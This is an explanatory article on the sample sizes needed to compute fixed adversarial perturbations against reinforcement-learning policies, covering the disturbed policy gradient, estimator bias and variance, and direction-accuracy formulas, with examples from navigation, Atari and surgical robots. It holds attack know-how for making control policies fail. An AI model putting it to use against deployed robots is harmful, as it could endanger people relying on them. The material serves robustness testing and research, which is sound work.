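# How many rollouts an adversarial attack on a reinforcement-learning policy needs

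## What it means to estimate an attack from rollouts

In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error: it takes actions in an environment, receives numerical rewards, and adjusts itself to increase them. Training produces a *policy*, a function that takes an observation as input and outputs an action or a probability for each possible action. Today the policy is nearly always a neural network. Such networks are sensitive to small, carefully chosen changes in their input, and an adversarial attack is a procedure for choosing those changes. Some attacks work on one input at a time. Others add a single fixed change to every input. The attacker has to compute this fixed change from sampled runs of the policy, and the result is mostly noise if there are too few runs.

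Ying, Qiaoben and colleagues (2022), in *Consistent Attack*, attacked robots that navigate by camera in Habitat, a simulator of indoor spaces. In each episode, the robot has up to 500 actions to reach a given point. At each step, its *observation* is a colour or depth image from its camera. The policy picks an action, the robot moves, and the environment gives a *reward* that depends on the distance to the goal. The full record of observations, actions and rewards from one episode is called a *trajectory* or *rollout*.

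The *return* is the sum of the rewards in a trajectory. Many studies discount it by multiplying a reward t steps ahead by γ^t, with γ slightly below 1, so that distant rewards count for less. Training increases the expected return, the average over all the trajectories the policy could produce. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training* (Schott, Delas and colleagues, 2024) gives the same definitions in general form. Without an attack, the depth-camera robot reached its goal in 93% of episodes on the smallest of the three test sets.

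An observation attack adds a perturbation δ to the image before the policy receives it. The building, the robot's motors and the rewards do not change. Any loss must therefore come from poor choices of action, as *Pessimistic-Behavior / Greedy-Target Q-Learning against Adversarial State Perturbations* (2026) points out. The trained and frozen policy under attack is the *victim policy*, and the same policy with δ added to its observations is the *disturbed policy*.

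Without a limit on δ the attacker could simply black out the camera. So every study sets a *perturbation budget* ε, the largest size allowed for δ, in one of two common norms:

- The l2 norm of δ is the square root of the sum of its squared entries.
- The l∞ norm of δ is its largest entry in absolute value.

An l∞ budget lets the attacker change every pixel by up to ε, while an l2 budget lets the attacker concentrate the whole change on a few pixels. Ying and colleagues used l2 and stated the budget as a typical change per input value (ε/√d, where d is the number of values in the image). *Real-time Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Tekgul and Marchal, 2021) used l∞, with budgets of up to 0.01 for most of its Atari tests, on pixel values from 0 to 1.

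Attackers also differ in what they know. In a *white-box* attack, the attacker has the victim's architecture and parameters and can compute gradients, which measure how the output changes when each pixel changes slightly. In a *black-box* attack, the attacker lacks the parameters. *Characterizing Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Xiao, Pan and colleagues, 2019) divides black-box attackers by whether they can *query* the victim, meaning submit an observation of their choice and read the output.

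### One perturbation per frame, or one for all frames

*Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies* (Huang, Papernot and colleagues, 2017) describes an early and influential attack on trained policies that needed no rollouts to compute, because the attacker had access to each frame. For every frame of four Atari games, the method takes the gradient of a loss with respect to the image and moves each pixel by ε in the direction that makes the policy's preferred action less likely. In many cases an l∞ budget of 0.001, less than one brightness level of an 8-bit image, cut the score by half or more. Huang and colleagues ran ten rollouts per setting only to measure the damage.

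A *universal perturbation* is one fixed δ that the attacker adds to every observation. Moosavi Dezfooli (2017), in *Universal Adversarial Perturbations*, defined it for image classifiers: a vector within a norm bound that changes the classifier's decision on at least a chosen share of the images from some distribution. That share is the *fooling rate*. For a policy, Ying and colleagues replaced the fooling rate with the return. They look for

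δ* = the δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε that makes J(δ) smallest, where J(δ) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …]

and the rewards r₀, r₁, r₂ and so on are those the disturbed policy collects.

The appeal of a fixed perturbation δ is mostly practical. Ying and colleagues argue that breaking into a robot's software at every time step is unrealistic, whereas a patch stuck on the sensor produces the same disturbance in every image. Tekgul and Marchal point out that their Atari agents act on the last four images together, so an attacker who recomputes the perturbation each time would have to rewrite images already in the agent's memory. With a fixed δ, the attacker only has to add it to each image as it arrives.

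Fixing δ in advance usually weakens an attack, though not always. *CIVA* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared attacks on DreamerV3, an agent that acts on a running internal summary of past images, not just the latest image. On a simulated walking task, a fixed perturbation cut the reward by 23%, more than any of four established attacks that recompute the perturbation for each frame (2% to 19%). On the game Pong, the fixed perturbation cut the reward by 14%, against 67% for the best of those four. These are averages over five episodes, so the exact ranking deserves little weight, but they give little reason to dismiss fixed perturbations as too weak to matter.

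The attacker has to work from a sample because the expectation in the definition covers every start point, every building and every random choice of action, which nobody can enumerate. The attacker collects some trajectories, computes the δ that would do the most damage on average across them (in practice by following a gradient of the return), and then freezes it. The frozen δ has to work in corridors that the attacker has never seen. If three of five sampled runs passed the same glass door, δ may exploit that door and do little elsewhere. *Adversarial Vulnerabilities of Learned Telesurgery Policies* (Jin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports an extreme case on a surgical robot, where a fixed perturbation computed from recordings of one surgical task transferred poorly to another.

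Unlike a classifier's answers, a policy's actions affect its later inputs, which adds a difficulty to estimating an attack. A robot that turns left because of δ sees different rooms from then on. Schott, Gherbi and colleagues (2026) stress in *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* that the effects of perturbations compound along the trajectory. Recordings of the undisturbed robot can therefore miss the places it would visit under attack.

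### Four ways to count a sample

Researchers report the size of the sample in four different units, and a number in one says little about a number in another.

A *trajectory* is one complete run; Ying and colleagues used 5, 10 and 15. *Frames* are the individual observations used in the computation. Wang and colleagues used 600, all from undisturbed play, and Xiao and colleagues used the opening frames of an episode to attack the rest of it.

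*Queries* matter when the attacker has no gradients. The attacker can then estimate a gradient by slightly raising and then lowering the value of each pixel and comparing the victim's two outputs. Xiao and colleagues note that, for an image of 84 × 84 pixels, this takes 2 × 84 × 84 = 14,112 queries for a single frame.

*Environment steps* are the number of times the simulator advances, whether or not the attacker keeps the observation. In many Atari set-ups, this count differs from the number of decisions the victim makes. Tekgul and Marchal's agents, for example, choose an action at every fourth frame and repeat it in between.

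Suppose four papers each report a sample size of 600:

| Unit | What 600 amounts to in a published set-up |
|---|---|
| Trajectories | Up to 300,000 frames, at Ying and colleagues' limit of 500 actions |
| Frames | Part of a single trajectory, in Wang and colleagues' 1,000-step episodes |
| Queries | About 4% of the gradient at one frame, by Xiao and colleagues' pixel-by-pixel method |
| Environment steps | 150 decisions by the victim, in Tekgul and Marchal's Atari games |

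Between the top row and the second there is a factor of 500, and the query row does not even reach one frame.

Converting everything to frames would not solve the problem either. Consecutive frames look nearly alike, so an attacker learns much less from 500 frames of one walk down a corridor than from 500 frames of 500 different walks. Trajectories also differ in length, since a robot that arrives early contributes fewer frames than one that wanders until it runs out of actions.

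### What makes a direction useful

The budget fixes the size of a perturbation, so the attacker uses the sample to estimate its direction. In Ying and colleagues' procedure, the last step rescales δ to the full budget. An estimate made of pure noise therefore comes out as large as an accurate one, and the attacker can't tell them apart by size.

A direction δ is useful if adding it lowers the return, or the task success rate, on episodes that weren't used to compute it. Testing on the original episodes would favor a δ that fits their random variation.

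Measuring how much δ changes the policy's actions is easier than measuring how much reward it removes, but a changed action may be harmless. For example, the robot can go round a table on either side. In Wang and colleagues' comparison on the walking task, the attack that shifted the action probabilities furthest (a divergence of 1.35) cut the reward by 17%, while their own attack shifted them less (1.13) and cut it by 26%.

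A drop in return still has to be compared with a baseline, because any disturbance of that size might have lowered the return. The standard baseline is random noise within the same budget. *Vulnerability Analysis for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026), for example, draws each entry uniformly between −ε and ε, without any information about the victim, to test whether unstructured noise is enough to cause safety violations. For a universal perturbation, the closest match is a single random draw that stays fixed for the episode, which Xiao and colleagues used. They found it ineffective, and Tekgul and Marchal also saw no significant drop from random noise.

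Random noise is a weak attack mostly because of geometry. In a space of d dimensions, the cosine of the angle between a random direction and any given one is typically around 1/√d in magnitude. A colour image of 64 × 64 pixels has d = 12,288, so the cosine is about 0.009. If the policy responds roughly linearly to small changes, random noise has about 1% of the effect of the best perturbation of the same l2 length. Random noise is therefore a natural zero point for measuring an attack's strength, since an attacker can produce it without sampling any rollouts.

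Perturbations with the same l∞ budget can differ in l2 length. Uniform noise between −ε and ε has only about 58% of the l2 length of a perturbation that changes every pixel by +ε or −ε. For attacks that use the whole budget, noise that randomly adds +ε or −ε to each pixel would be a fairer baseline.

Jin and colleagues' experiments on the physical surgical robot show the baseline at work. Their policies learned by imitating a human operator and not from rewards, so the measure is task success. They tested three policies on two tasks, with ten trials for each combination. Adding up the six combinations gives:

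| Perturbation | Successes in 60 trials |
|---|---|
| None | 43 |
| Random noise | 40 |
| One fixed perturbation | 17 |
| Recomputed for every frame | 0 |

Ten trials is a small sample, so one policy's drop from nine successes to six on one task under the fixed perturbation could be luck. The combined results are harder to attribute to luck, because the fixed perturbation always reduced successes by at least three in ten, while noise never reduced any policy's successes by more than one.

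Wang and colleagues ran a stricter version of the baseline. Their attack restricts δ to mixtures of 32 fixed directions extracted from the 600 sampled frames, and recomputes the mixture at every step. When they replaced the 32 estimated directions with 32 random ones and left the rest of the attack unchanged, it reduced reward by 6.90% instead of 26.07%. Most of the attack's strength therefore came from the sample, but optimising within random directions still had some effect.

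### Limited attackers and cautious testers

Some attackers can't choose how much data they collect. Tekgul and Marchal assume an attacker who watches the victim for a single episode and can't reset the environment. The attacker in *Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems* (2026) has even less information. This attacker has prerecorded demonstrations of the task, which may not come from the victim, and no access to parameters, gradients or extra queries. The attack does still recompute its perturbation at each step, using a substitute policy. Such attackers need to know whether the recordings they have are enough.

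A company testing its robot's robustness, by contrast, has the parameters and can run the simulator as often as it likes, so it chooses the sample size and pays for it. The risk is that it stops too early. The tester wants to know J(δ*), the expected return under the worst perturbation in the budget, but measures the return under an estimated perturbation. Since δ* is by definition the worst, the measured return can only be equal or higher, apart from chance in the evaluation episodes. Errors in the direction therefore never cancel out, because any effect they have on the expected return makes the policy look more robust than it is.

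The mistake can be large. When Ying and colleagues computed one of their attacks from five trajectories, the depth-camera robot still reached its goal in 49% of episodes, but with fifteen trajectories and the same budget, it did so in only 16%. They present this as evidence about the attack, but it also matters for testing, because a tester who stopped at five trajectories would have reported about three times the success rate found with the better-sampled attack. Testers who save on computation instead of data can make the same mistake. *RoAd-RL* (2026), a library and benchmark for testing policies, notes that attacks that refine a perturbation over several steps often beat those that take only one.

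## The gradient of the return with respect to a fixed perturbation

To find a damaging δ, an attacker needs to know how the expected return J(δ) responds to a small change in δ. Anyone with the victim's parameters can easily compute how each pixel affects the probability of each action. But the return also depends on where those actions take the robot, and a simulator of buildings usually provides no gradients. Ying and colleagues avoided the need for simulator gradients by adapting the policy gradient theorem, a standard result used to train policies.

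### The disturbed decision process

The theorem applies to a *Markov decision process*, in which the next state and the reward depend only on the current state and action. In state s, the policy takes action a with probability π(a|s), the reward is R(s, a), and the next state is s′ with probability P(s′|s, a). Ying and colleagues treat the camera image as the state. Under attack, the policy takes action a with probability π(a|s+δ), but the reward and next state still depend on the true state s.

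Because δ is fixed, it can be treated as part of the policy. Running the victim under attack is the same as running the perturbed policy, π_δ(a|s) = π(a|s+δ), in the original environment. This makes δ a policy parameter, so the attacker can optimize it with the methods used to train policies, reversing the sign to minimize the return. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (Zhang, Chen et al., 2020) treats perturbations that vary from state to state the same way, provided the rule that produces them stays fixed.

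The derivation needs three quantities, all defined under attack:

- Q_δ(s, a) is the expected discounted return from taking action a in state s and following the disturbed policy afterwards.
- V_δ(s) is the average of Q_δ(s, a) over the actions the disturbed policy might take in s.
- d_δ(s) is the share of time the disturbed policy spends in s, with step t weighted by γ^t.

### Deriving the gradient

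1. By definition, V_δ(s) = Σₐ π(a|s+δ) Q_δ(s, a). A change in δ affects both factors, so the product rule gives two terms:

   ∇V_δ(s) = Σₐ Q_δ(s, a) ∇π(a|s+δ) + Σₐ π(a|s+δ) ∇Q_δ(s, a)

2. The value of an action is its immediate reward plus γ times the average value of the next state. The perturbation alters neither the reward for a given action nor the transition probabilities, so ∇Q_δ(s, a) is just γ times the average of ∇V_δ(s′) over the next states s′.

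3. Putting step 2 into step 1, the gradient at s is a local term, Σₐ Q_δ(s, a) ∇π(a|s+δ), plus γ times the average gradient at the next state. The same holds at the next state, and at the one after that. Unrolling the whole chain and grouping the local terms by state gives

   ∇J(δ) = 1/(1−γ) · Σₛ d_δ(s) Σₐ Q_δ(s, a) ∇π(a|s+δ)

4. Since ∇π = π ∇log π, the sum over actions becomes an average over the actions the disturbed policy actually takes:

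   ∇J(δ) = 1/(1−γ) · E[ Q_δ(s, a) ∇log π(a|s+δ) ]

This is Ying and colleagues' *disturbed policy gradient theorem*. The gradient of the return is an average, over the states visited under attack, of the action's value times the gradient of that action's log-probability. Because δ is added to the image, the log-probability has the same gradient with respect to δ as with respect to the network's input, and the attacker can compute it by backpropagation. The attacker doesn't need to differentiate the simulator, which only has to return the next image and the reward.

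Li, Lv and colleagues (2025), in *On the Tension Between Optimality and Adversarial Robustness in Policy Optimization*, derive the same result more briefly. The probability of a trajectory is a product of policy terms and environment terms, and only the policy terms depend on δ. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum, so ∇J(δ) is the average over trajectories of the return times the sum of the ∇log π terms. Rewards received before an action can be left out of that action's term, because the action could not have influenced them. Including them keeps the gradient estimate correct on average but adds noise.

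Suppose a robot can turn right, with a value of 5, or left, with a value of 2. The two probabilities add up to 1, so δ lowers one by as much as it raises the other. The state therefore contributes the difference in value, 5 − 2, times the gradient of the probability of turning right. If the two turns had the same value, the state would contribute nothing, however easily δ could change the robot's choice.

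### Why old runs go stale

The visited states and the values of actions depend on δ, so trajectories recorded at one δ give the wrong average at another. *Momentum-Based Policy Gradient Methods* (2020) contrasts this with supervised learning, where the data distribution stays the same while the learner adjusts its parameters.

Ying and colleagues' algorithm therefore collects new runs at each step. It starts at δ = 0. In each step, it runs the current disturbed policy l times, estimates the gradient, and moves δ a little against it. After n steps, it scales δ to the full budget. The trajectory count is the total number of runs, m = n × l. Fifteen trajectories could mean five steps of three runs each or one step of fifteen. The single step gives a less noisy gradient estimate, but all its runs come from the undisturbed robot because δ starts at zero.

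An attacker who relies on clean runs misjudges how much a mistake affects the return, as well as which places the robot will visit. *Trust Region Policy Optimization* (2015) describes the same problem in policy training: an estimate built on the old policy's trajectories accounts for the first time the new policy takes a different action, but not for later differences. This matters for a fixed perturbation because it changes the policy's actions throughout the episode.

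Suppose a robot fails only if it takes the wrong turn at two junctions in a row, because after a single mistake it can still turn back. If δ causes a wrong turn at each junction with probability q, the robot fails with probability q². At q = 0 the slope of q² is zero, so the gradient from clean runs doesn't show the attacker that causing wrong turns would help. At q = 0.5 the robot fails a quarter of the time, and raising q by 0.01 adds about one percentage point to the failure rate. The attacker can discover this effect only from runs in which the robot already makes mistakes.

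For a small enough δ, clean runs still estimate the gradient well, and at δ = 0 the estimate is unbiased. *Taylor Expansion Policy Optimization* (2020) describes how such approximations worsen as the two policies move apart, and limits the size of each update. This limit suits training better than attack, since an attacker who uses the whole budget wants the perturbed policy to behave as differently as possible from the original.

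Reusing clean data is nonetheless common. Wang and colleagues describe a universal attack that takes repeated gradient steps on one stored buffer of clean observations, and Jin and colleagues average their attack loss over every image in the victim's training dataset. Jin and colleagues' attacker has little choice, because the perturbation must be ready before the surgical robot is deployed. By contrast, *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (2021) treats the attack as a separate decision process, in which a second policy learns through live interaction how to perturb each state. Nakanishi, Kubo and colleagues (2025), in *Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness*, note that alternating between training an agent and training such an adversary doubles the number of training steps.

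### Four signals an attacker can average

The theorem weights each ∇log π by Q_δ(s, a), which the attacker does not know. Ying and colleagues propose three substitutes for it and compare their attacks with an older objective that uses no values. Every option requires white-box access.

| Signal | What the attacker needs besides the victim's parameters | Bias left after unlimited runs | Source of variance |
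|---|---|---|---|
| Plain universal objective | Observations from clean runs | Ignores what actions are worth; uses the wrong states | Which states the sample contains |
| Victim's own critic | The critic and fresh disturbed runs | The critic's errors, and its assumption that no attack follows | Which states and actions the sample contains |
| Observed return-to-go | Rewards from fresh disturbed runs | None, apart from a shortcut in discounting | The sampled states and actions, and everything random later in the run |
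| Record of reaching the goal | Success or failure of fresh disturbed runs | None for reaching the goal, apart from the same shortcut; other rewards are ignored | The sampled states and actions, and which runs happen to succeed |

The plain objective comes from image classification. The attacker notes the victim's preferred action in each recorded state and looks for the δ that makes those actions least likely on average. Every state gets the same weight, so a perturbation can score well by changing the robot's actions in open rooms, where any direction is acceptable. This happens because the objective accounts only for the victim's network. *Who Is the Strongest Enemy?* (2021) points out that a perturbation's effect on the return depends on both the network and the environment's dynamics.

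Zhang and colleagues prove that the drop in value under the worst perturbation is at most a constant times the largest shift in action probabilities that the budget allows, so an attack that barely changes the actions can't do much harm. But at γ = 0.99 the constant is about 19,800 times the largest reward, while no return can fall by more than 200 times that reward, so the bound is uninformative once the shift exceeds about 1%. An attack must change the victim's actions to work, but the theorem gives little reason to think that changing them is enough.

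The second signal, the victim's own critic, is at least an estimate of each action's value. The attacker uses the critic's value for each visited state and action instead of the observed return, which removes the noise from later events. The critic may be inaccurate, and even a perfect one would be biased here. It was trained to estimate an action's value when the unperturbed policy chooses all later actions, but under a universal perturbation the perturbed policy chooses them.

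There is also the practical obstacle that Ying and colleagues' victims learned with PPO, a popular training algorithm. Zhang and colleagues point out that PPO learns only the value of a state, V(s), and not of an action, Q(s, a). Searching for a perturbed image with a low V(s) is the wrong approach, because it finds images that resemble bad situations rather than ones that provoke bad actions.

Zhang and colleagues' experiments on simulated walking robots show how much this can matter. Their attacks recompute δ at every step, so the figures say nothing directly about universal perturbations, but they do compare the signals. One attack maximises the change in the action, one uses the V(s) learned during training, and one uses a new Q(s, a) that the attacker learns from runs of the frozen victim. These are average rewards over 50 episodes:

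| Robot | No attack | Change in action | Critic from training | Newly learned critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,168 | 1,505 | 1,799 | 779 |
| Walker2d | 4,620 | 4,469 | 4,589 | 914 |
| Humanoid | 5,271 | 1,140 | 5,495 | 1,036 |

On Walker2d, the attack that changed the actions as much as possible reduced the robot's reward by only 3%, while the attack with the new critic reduced it by 80%. On Humanoid the two attacks were almost equally damaging, so how much less damage an attack does by ignoring values depends heavily on the task. The critic from training wasn't useful for attacking either robot. Part of the new critic's advantage comes from having the right target, and part from an extra training term that keeps its values from jumping when the action changes slightly, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of accuracy.

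To compute the return-to-go, the attacker adds up the discounted rewards that followed the action in the disturbed run. Li and colleagues call this an unbiased estimate of the action's value, Q_δ(s, a). It is unbiased because that value is the average of the return-to-go over all the ways the run could continue. Ying and colleagues call their attack *Reward UAP* (universal adversarial perturbation) when it weights the gradients by either the return-to-go or the critic.

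The drawback of this estimate is its variance. Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015) explain in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation* that the variance grows with the length of the task, because the effect of one action is mixed up with the effects of all the others. In a 500-step episode, the robot's tenth action gets credit or blame for the effects of the 490 that follow. The attacker can remove some of this noise by subtracting a *baseline*, a typical return for the state, from the observed return. This adds no bias as long as the baseline doesn't depend on the action. Ying and colleagues' formula has no baseline, so if every run returned between 6 and 7, the common 6 would contribute only noise.

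Ying and colleagues' estimator for Reward UAP also takes a shortcut by giving every step full weight, whereas the theorem weights step t by γ^t. This shortcut is common in policy training, and *Off-Policy Policy Gradient with State Distribution Correction* (2019) suggests this is because the correct weights shrink exponentially, so late steps would hardly be used. At γ = 0.99, step 300 would count for 5% as much as the first step.

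Nota and Thomas (2019), in *Is the Policy Gradient a Gradient?*, prove that the resulting update need not be the gradient of any function, and they construct a task in which it leads to the worst possible policy. However, that task uses γ = 0, and in their general counterexample the discrepancy is proportional to 1 − γ, so the shortcut probably does an attacker little harm when γ is close to 1. It may even help an attacker who cares about the success rate, which is undiscounted.

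The last signal is whether the robot reached its goal. Ying and colleagues' *Trajectory UAP* gives the action at step t the weight γ^(T−t) if the run reached the goal at step T, and zero if it did not. The attacker can judge success by watching the robot, so it needs no access to the rewards.

This signal is the return-to-go for a simpler reward, which is 1 at the goal and 0 everywhere else. Ying and colleagues describe using it as calculating the disturbed Q function directly, but one run's outcome is still a noisy measure of an action's average value. Their claim that the signal is more stable is plausible because its weights always lie between 0 and 1, but the weights favour the end of a run. In a successful 200-step run at γ = 0.99, the last actions get a weight near 1 and the first about 0.13. With the missing γ^t restored, every action in the run would get the same weight, about 0.13.

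### More runs reduce noise but not bias

An estimate of the gradient can be noisy, meaning that another set of trajectories would have given a different estimate, or biased, meaning that even the average over infinitely many sets would differ from the true gradient. Sampling more trajectories reduces the noise but not the bias. Schulman and colleagues consider bias the worse problem because it can lead to a poor solution "even with an unlimited number of samples".

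If the plain objective points 60 degrees away from the true gradient, its direction accuracy approaches 0.5 as trajectories are added, and once the noise is small, the thousandth trajectory adds almost nothing. The return-to-go's accuracy may be near zero after a few runs, but it keeps approaching 1. An attacker with five recordings might therefore do better with the biased signal, while a tester with a simulator and enough time to run many trajectories should prefer the unbiased one. Even then, the tester may not find the worst δ, because J(δ) can have many local minima and gradient descent may settle in any of them.

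Research on policy training has found the same trade-off. Schulman and colleagues' estimator blends the two signals with a setting λ. At λ = 0 it uses one observed reward and then the critic's estimate, and at λ = 1 it uses the full observed return minus a baseline. *Towards Generalization and Simplicity in Continuous Control* (2017) found that accepting a small bias to reduce variance (λ = 0.97) gave fast early progress, while low bias mattered most for the best final performance.

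*SeeUPO* (2026) proves that the bias of the blended estimate of an action's advantage, its value relative to the policy's average in that state, is at most (1 + γ − 2γλ)/(1 − γλ) times the critic's largest error. For γ = 0.99 and λ = 0.95, this factor is about 1.8. Collecting more trajectories doesn't lower this limit. An attacker can lower it only by changing λ or improving the critic, and Ying and colleagues note that a critic for the disturbed policy needs retraining whenever δ changes.

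Their own experiment fits this account for these two attacks. Increasing the number of trajectories from five to fifteen did not strengthen the plain attack but made Reward UAP much stronger.

### When the goal-only signal runs dry

Trajectory UAP's formula gives a failed run zero weight at every step, so failed runs contribute nothing to the gradient. This drawback is deduced from the formula, not measured. If the attacker collects 20 runs and the robot succeeds 10% of the time, only about two runs contribute. There is a 12% chance that none succeeds, in which case the estimated gradient is exactly zero and δ doesn't change. There is a 39% chance that the estimate depends on at most one run.

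The problem gets worse as the attack becomes more effective. At δ = 0, the depth-camera robot reaches its goal in 93% of episodes, so nearly every early run counts. Once δ has cut the success rate to 1%, the attacker needs about 100 runs for each one that counts. Reward UAP is less affected, because even in a failed run the rewards depend on how close the robot came to its goal.

Subtracting a baseline from each outcome helps most at the start of the attack, when the attacker has plenty of successful runs anyway. If the baseline is the average success rate, failed runs get a negative weight instead of zero. Assuming for simplicity that there is no discounting and that the ∇log π terms are about equally large in successful and failed runs, this multiplies the variance of the gradient estimate by one minus the success rate. The variance falls fourteenfold at a success rate of 93%, but only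 by a tenth at a success rate of 10%.

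## How the error of the estimated direction falls with more trajectories

An unbiased gradient estimate from one trajectory is the true gradient plus noise, and the noise is often many times longer than the gradient. Averaging over more trajectories shrinks the noise at a known rate, so an attacker who knows how noisy one trajectory is can predict how accurate the attack direction will be from 5, 15 or 80 trajectories.

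### Averaging divides the variance by N

Let g be the true gradient of the return with respect to δ, and let g₁, …, g_N be the estimates from N independent trajectories, all run with the same δ. We assume each estimate equals g on average. Let V be the total variance of one estimate, which is the expected value of ‖gᵢ − g‖² and equals the sum of its coordinates' variances.

The attacker uses the mean, ĝ = (g₁ + … + g_N)/N. Its squared error is a double sum over pairs of trajectories:

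‖ĝ − g‖² = (1/N²) Σᵢ Σⱼ (gᵢ − g)·(gⱼ − g)

The errors of two different trajectories are independent and average zero, so their product also averages zero. Only the N terms with i = j remain, and each averages V, so the expected squared error is N·V/N² = V/N. Going from 5 trajectories to 15 cuts the expected squared error to a third and the typical error by 42%. Halving the typical error takes four times as many trajectories.

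An error of a given size does more harm when the gradient is short, so the useful quantity is the noise ratio, R = V/‖g‖². After N trajectories, the expected squared error is R/N times the squared length of the gradient. *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training* (McCandlish, Kaplan and Amodei, 2018) derives the same relation for training batches and calls R the simple noise scale.

### The direction accuracy formula

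Direction accuracy is the cosine of the angle between ĝ and g, or ĝ·g divided by ‖ĝ‖‖g‖.

1. Since ĝ equals g on average, ĝ·g averages ‖g‖².
2. The squared length of ĝ averages ‖g‖² + V/N, because noise adds length. This equals ‖g‖²(1 + R/N).
3. Putting these averages into the definition gives

   direction accuracy ≈ 1/√(1 + R/N)

For an l2 budget, this number has a direct meaning. A small perturbation δ changes the return by about g·δ, so the largest first-order drop is ε‖g‖. A perturbation of the same length along the estimated direction gets that drop times the direction accuracy. With R = 20, the formula gives:

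| Trajectories N | Direction accuracy | Angle to the true gradient |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.45 | 63° |
| 10 | 0.58 | 55° |
| 15 | 0.65 | 49° |
| 20 | 0.71 | 45° |
| 80 | 0.89 | 27° |

The value R = 20 is illustrative and was not measured on any robot, but the curve has the same shape for every R. Accuracy grows roughly as √N while N is well below R, reaches 0.71 at N = R, and then flattens. An accuracy of 0.9 takes about 4.3R trajectories and 0.99 takes about 49R, or 85 and nearly 1,000 when R = 20.

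The number of pixels affects the formula only through R. A single trajectory gives an accuracy of 0.22 at R = 20, about 24 times the accuracy of a random direction in a 64 × 64 colour image.

Noise reduces an attacker's progress less than it reduces the progress of someone training a policy. McCandlish and colleagues find that the most progress one training step can make is proportional to 1/(1 + R/N), in the simplest case where the loss curves equally in all directions. This is the square of the direction accuracy, because the step points partly the wrong way and the best step is also shorter when the gradient is noisy. An attacker rescales δ to the full budget, so its progress is proportional to the direction accuracy itself.

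### When the formula holds

Wei, Pu and colleagues (2026), in *To Critic Or Not To Critic*, derive a more general version, c/√(1 + R/N), for estimates that may be biased. Here c is the accuracy with unlimited trajectories, and R is the ratio of the variance to the squared length of the biased mean. They tested the formula on two simulated control tasks: Pendulum, where the policy swings up a pole, and HalfCheetah, a running robot. They computed a reference gradient from about two million trajectories per policy. They then estimated c and R from batches of 65,536 trajectories and predicted the accuracy of smaller batches, down to 16. The median error of the predictions was 0.003 in HalfCheetah and 0.015 in Pendulum. At 16 trajectories in Pendulum it was 0.047, which is still small enough for planning an attack.

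Only step 3 of the derivation is approximate, because it replaces the average of a ratio with a ratio of averages. Wei and colleagues prove that the resulting error is at most the standard deviation of ‖ĝ‖² divided by its mean. This relative spread is small when the noise is divided among many directions, because the fluctuations then cancel out. If all the noise lay along a single direction perpendicular to g and followed a normal distribution, the average accuracy at R = 20 and N = 5 would be 0.61 instead of 0.45.

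The formula also assumes that every trajectory comes from the same δ. Ying and colleagues split their trajectories over several steps and change δ after each one. If the gradient hardly changes across these steps, they add up to one average over all the trajectories, and N is the total number. If the gradient changes a lot, each step has its own direction accuracy, and N is the number of trajectories in that step.

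The formula covers only the first-order effect. At a large budget the return may not change linearly, so a direction with an accuracy of 0.65 could do more or less than 65% of the possible damage.

### Attacks that keep only the sign

With an l∞ budget, the best first-order attack moves every pixel by the full ε, up or down according to the sign of its gradient, so the attacker doesn't need to know the size of the gradient at each pixel.

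A coordinate with the right sign adds ε|gᵢ| to the first-order drop, and one with the wrong sign subtracts the same amount. If the sign is right with probability p, the coordinate adds on average p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1 times that amount. Suppose the mean of every coordinate in a one-trajectory estimate is 0.2 times its standard deviation. Averaging N trajectories raises this ratio to 0.2√N, so for normally distributed noise p = Φ(0.2√N), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution.

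These assumptions correspond to R = 1/0.2² = 25, which allows a comparison with an l2 attack. Each share in the table is relative to the best attack under the same norm:

| Trajectories N | Signs that are right | Share of best effect, l∞ sign attack | Share of best effect, l2 attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 67% | 0.35 | 0.41 |
| 15 | 78% | 0.56 | 0.61 |
| 100 | 98% | 0.95 | 0.89 |

The sign attack does slightly worse than the l2 attack with few trajectories, because it changes pixels by the full ε even when their estimated signs are close to random. It does better with many trajectories, because once a coordinate's sign is right, the remaining error in that coordinate no longer matters, whereas in the l2 attack it still makes the direction less accurate.

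In real images, the strength of the signal would vary between pixels. If half the pixels had a mean of 0.3 standard deviations and the other half 0.1, with equal noise in both, the sign attack would achieve 0.64 of the best effect at 15 trajectories and 0.92 at 100. The early gains would come mainly from the strong pixels, because the signs of the weak ones take more trajectories to estimate reliably. Correlated noise in neighbouring pixels would not change these averages, but it would make the result vary more from one set of trajectories to the next.

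### Why long episodes are noisier

Each step of an episode contributes a ∇log π term to the estimate. This term has mean zero given everything that happened before the step, because the action probabilities always add up to 1. Terms from different steps are therefore uncorrelated, so the expected squared length of their sum grows in proportion to the number of steps H, not to H².

The attacker multiplies the sum of the ∇log π terms by a return. Wei and colleagues distinguish two cases. If the return is a single outcome between 0 and 1, the variance is at most C·H, where H is the episode length and C is the largest mean squared length of one step's ∇log π term. Ying and colleagues' goal-only signal resembles this case. If the return is a sum of undiscounted rewards over the episode, it can grow with H, and squaring it adds two more factors of H, so the bound grows as H³. Doubling the episode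 length doubles the first bound and multiplies the second by eight.

Discounting limits this growth, because the discounted return can't exceed r_max/(1 − γ), where r_max is the largest reward. Papini, Pirotta and Restelli (2019), in *Smoothing Policies and Safe Policy Gradients*, give bounds for two unbiased estimators. One weights every action by the return of the whole episode. The other leaves out rewards received before the action. With κ for the bound on the mean squared length of one ∇log π term and T for the episode length, the variance of the average over N trajectories is at most

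- T κ r_max² (1 − γ^T)² / (N(1 − γ)²) with the whole return,
- κ r_max² (1 − γ^T) / (N(1 − γ)³) without the earlier rewards.

The first bound keeps growing with T, while the second levels off. At γ = 0.99, the second bound is higher for episodes shorter than about 135 steps, but it is about a fifth of the first for a 500-step episode. This suggests a large reduction in variance for long episodes, but both bounds are upper limits, so the true variances may have a different ratio.

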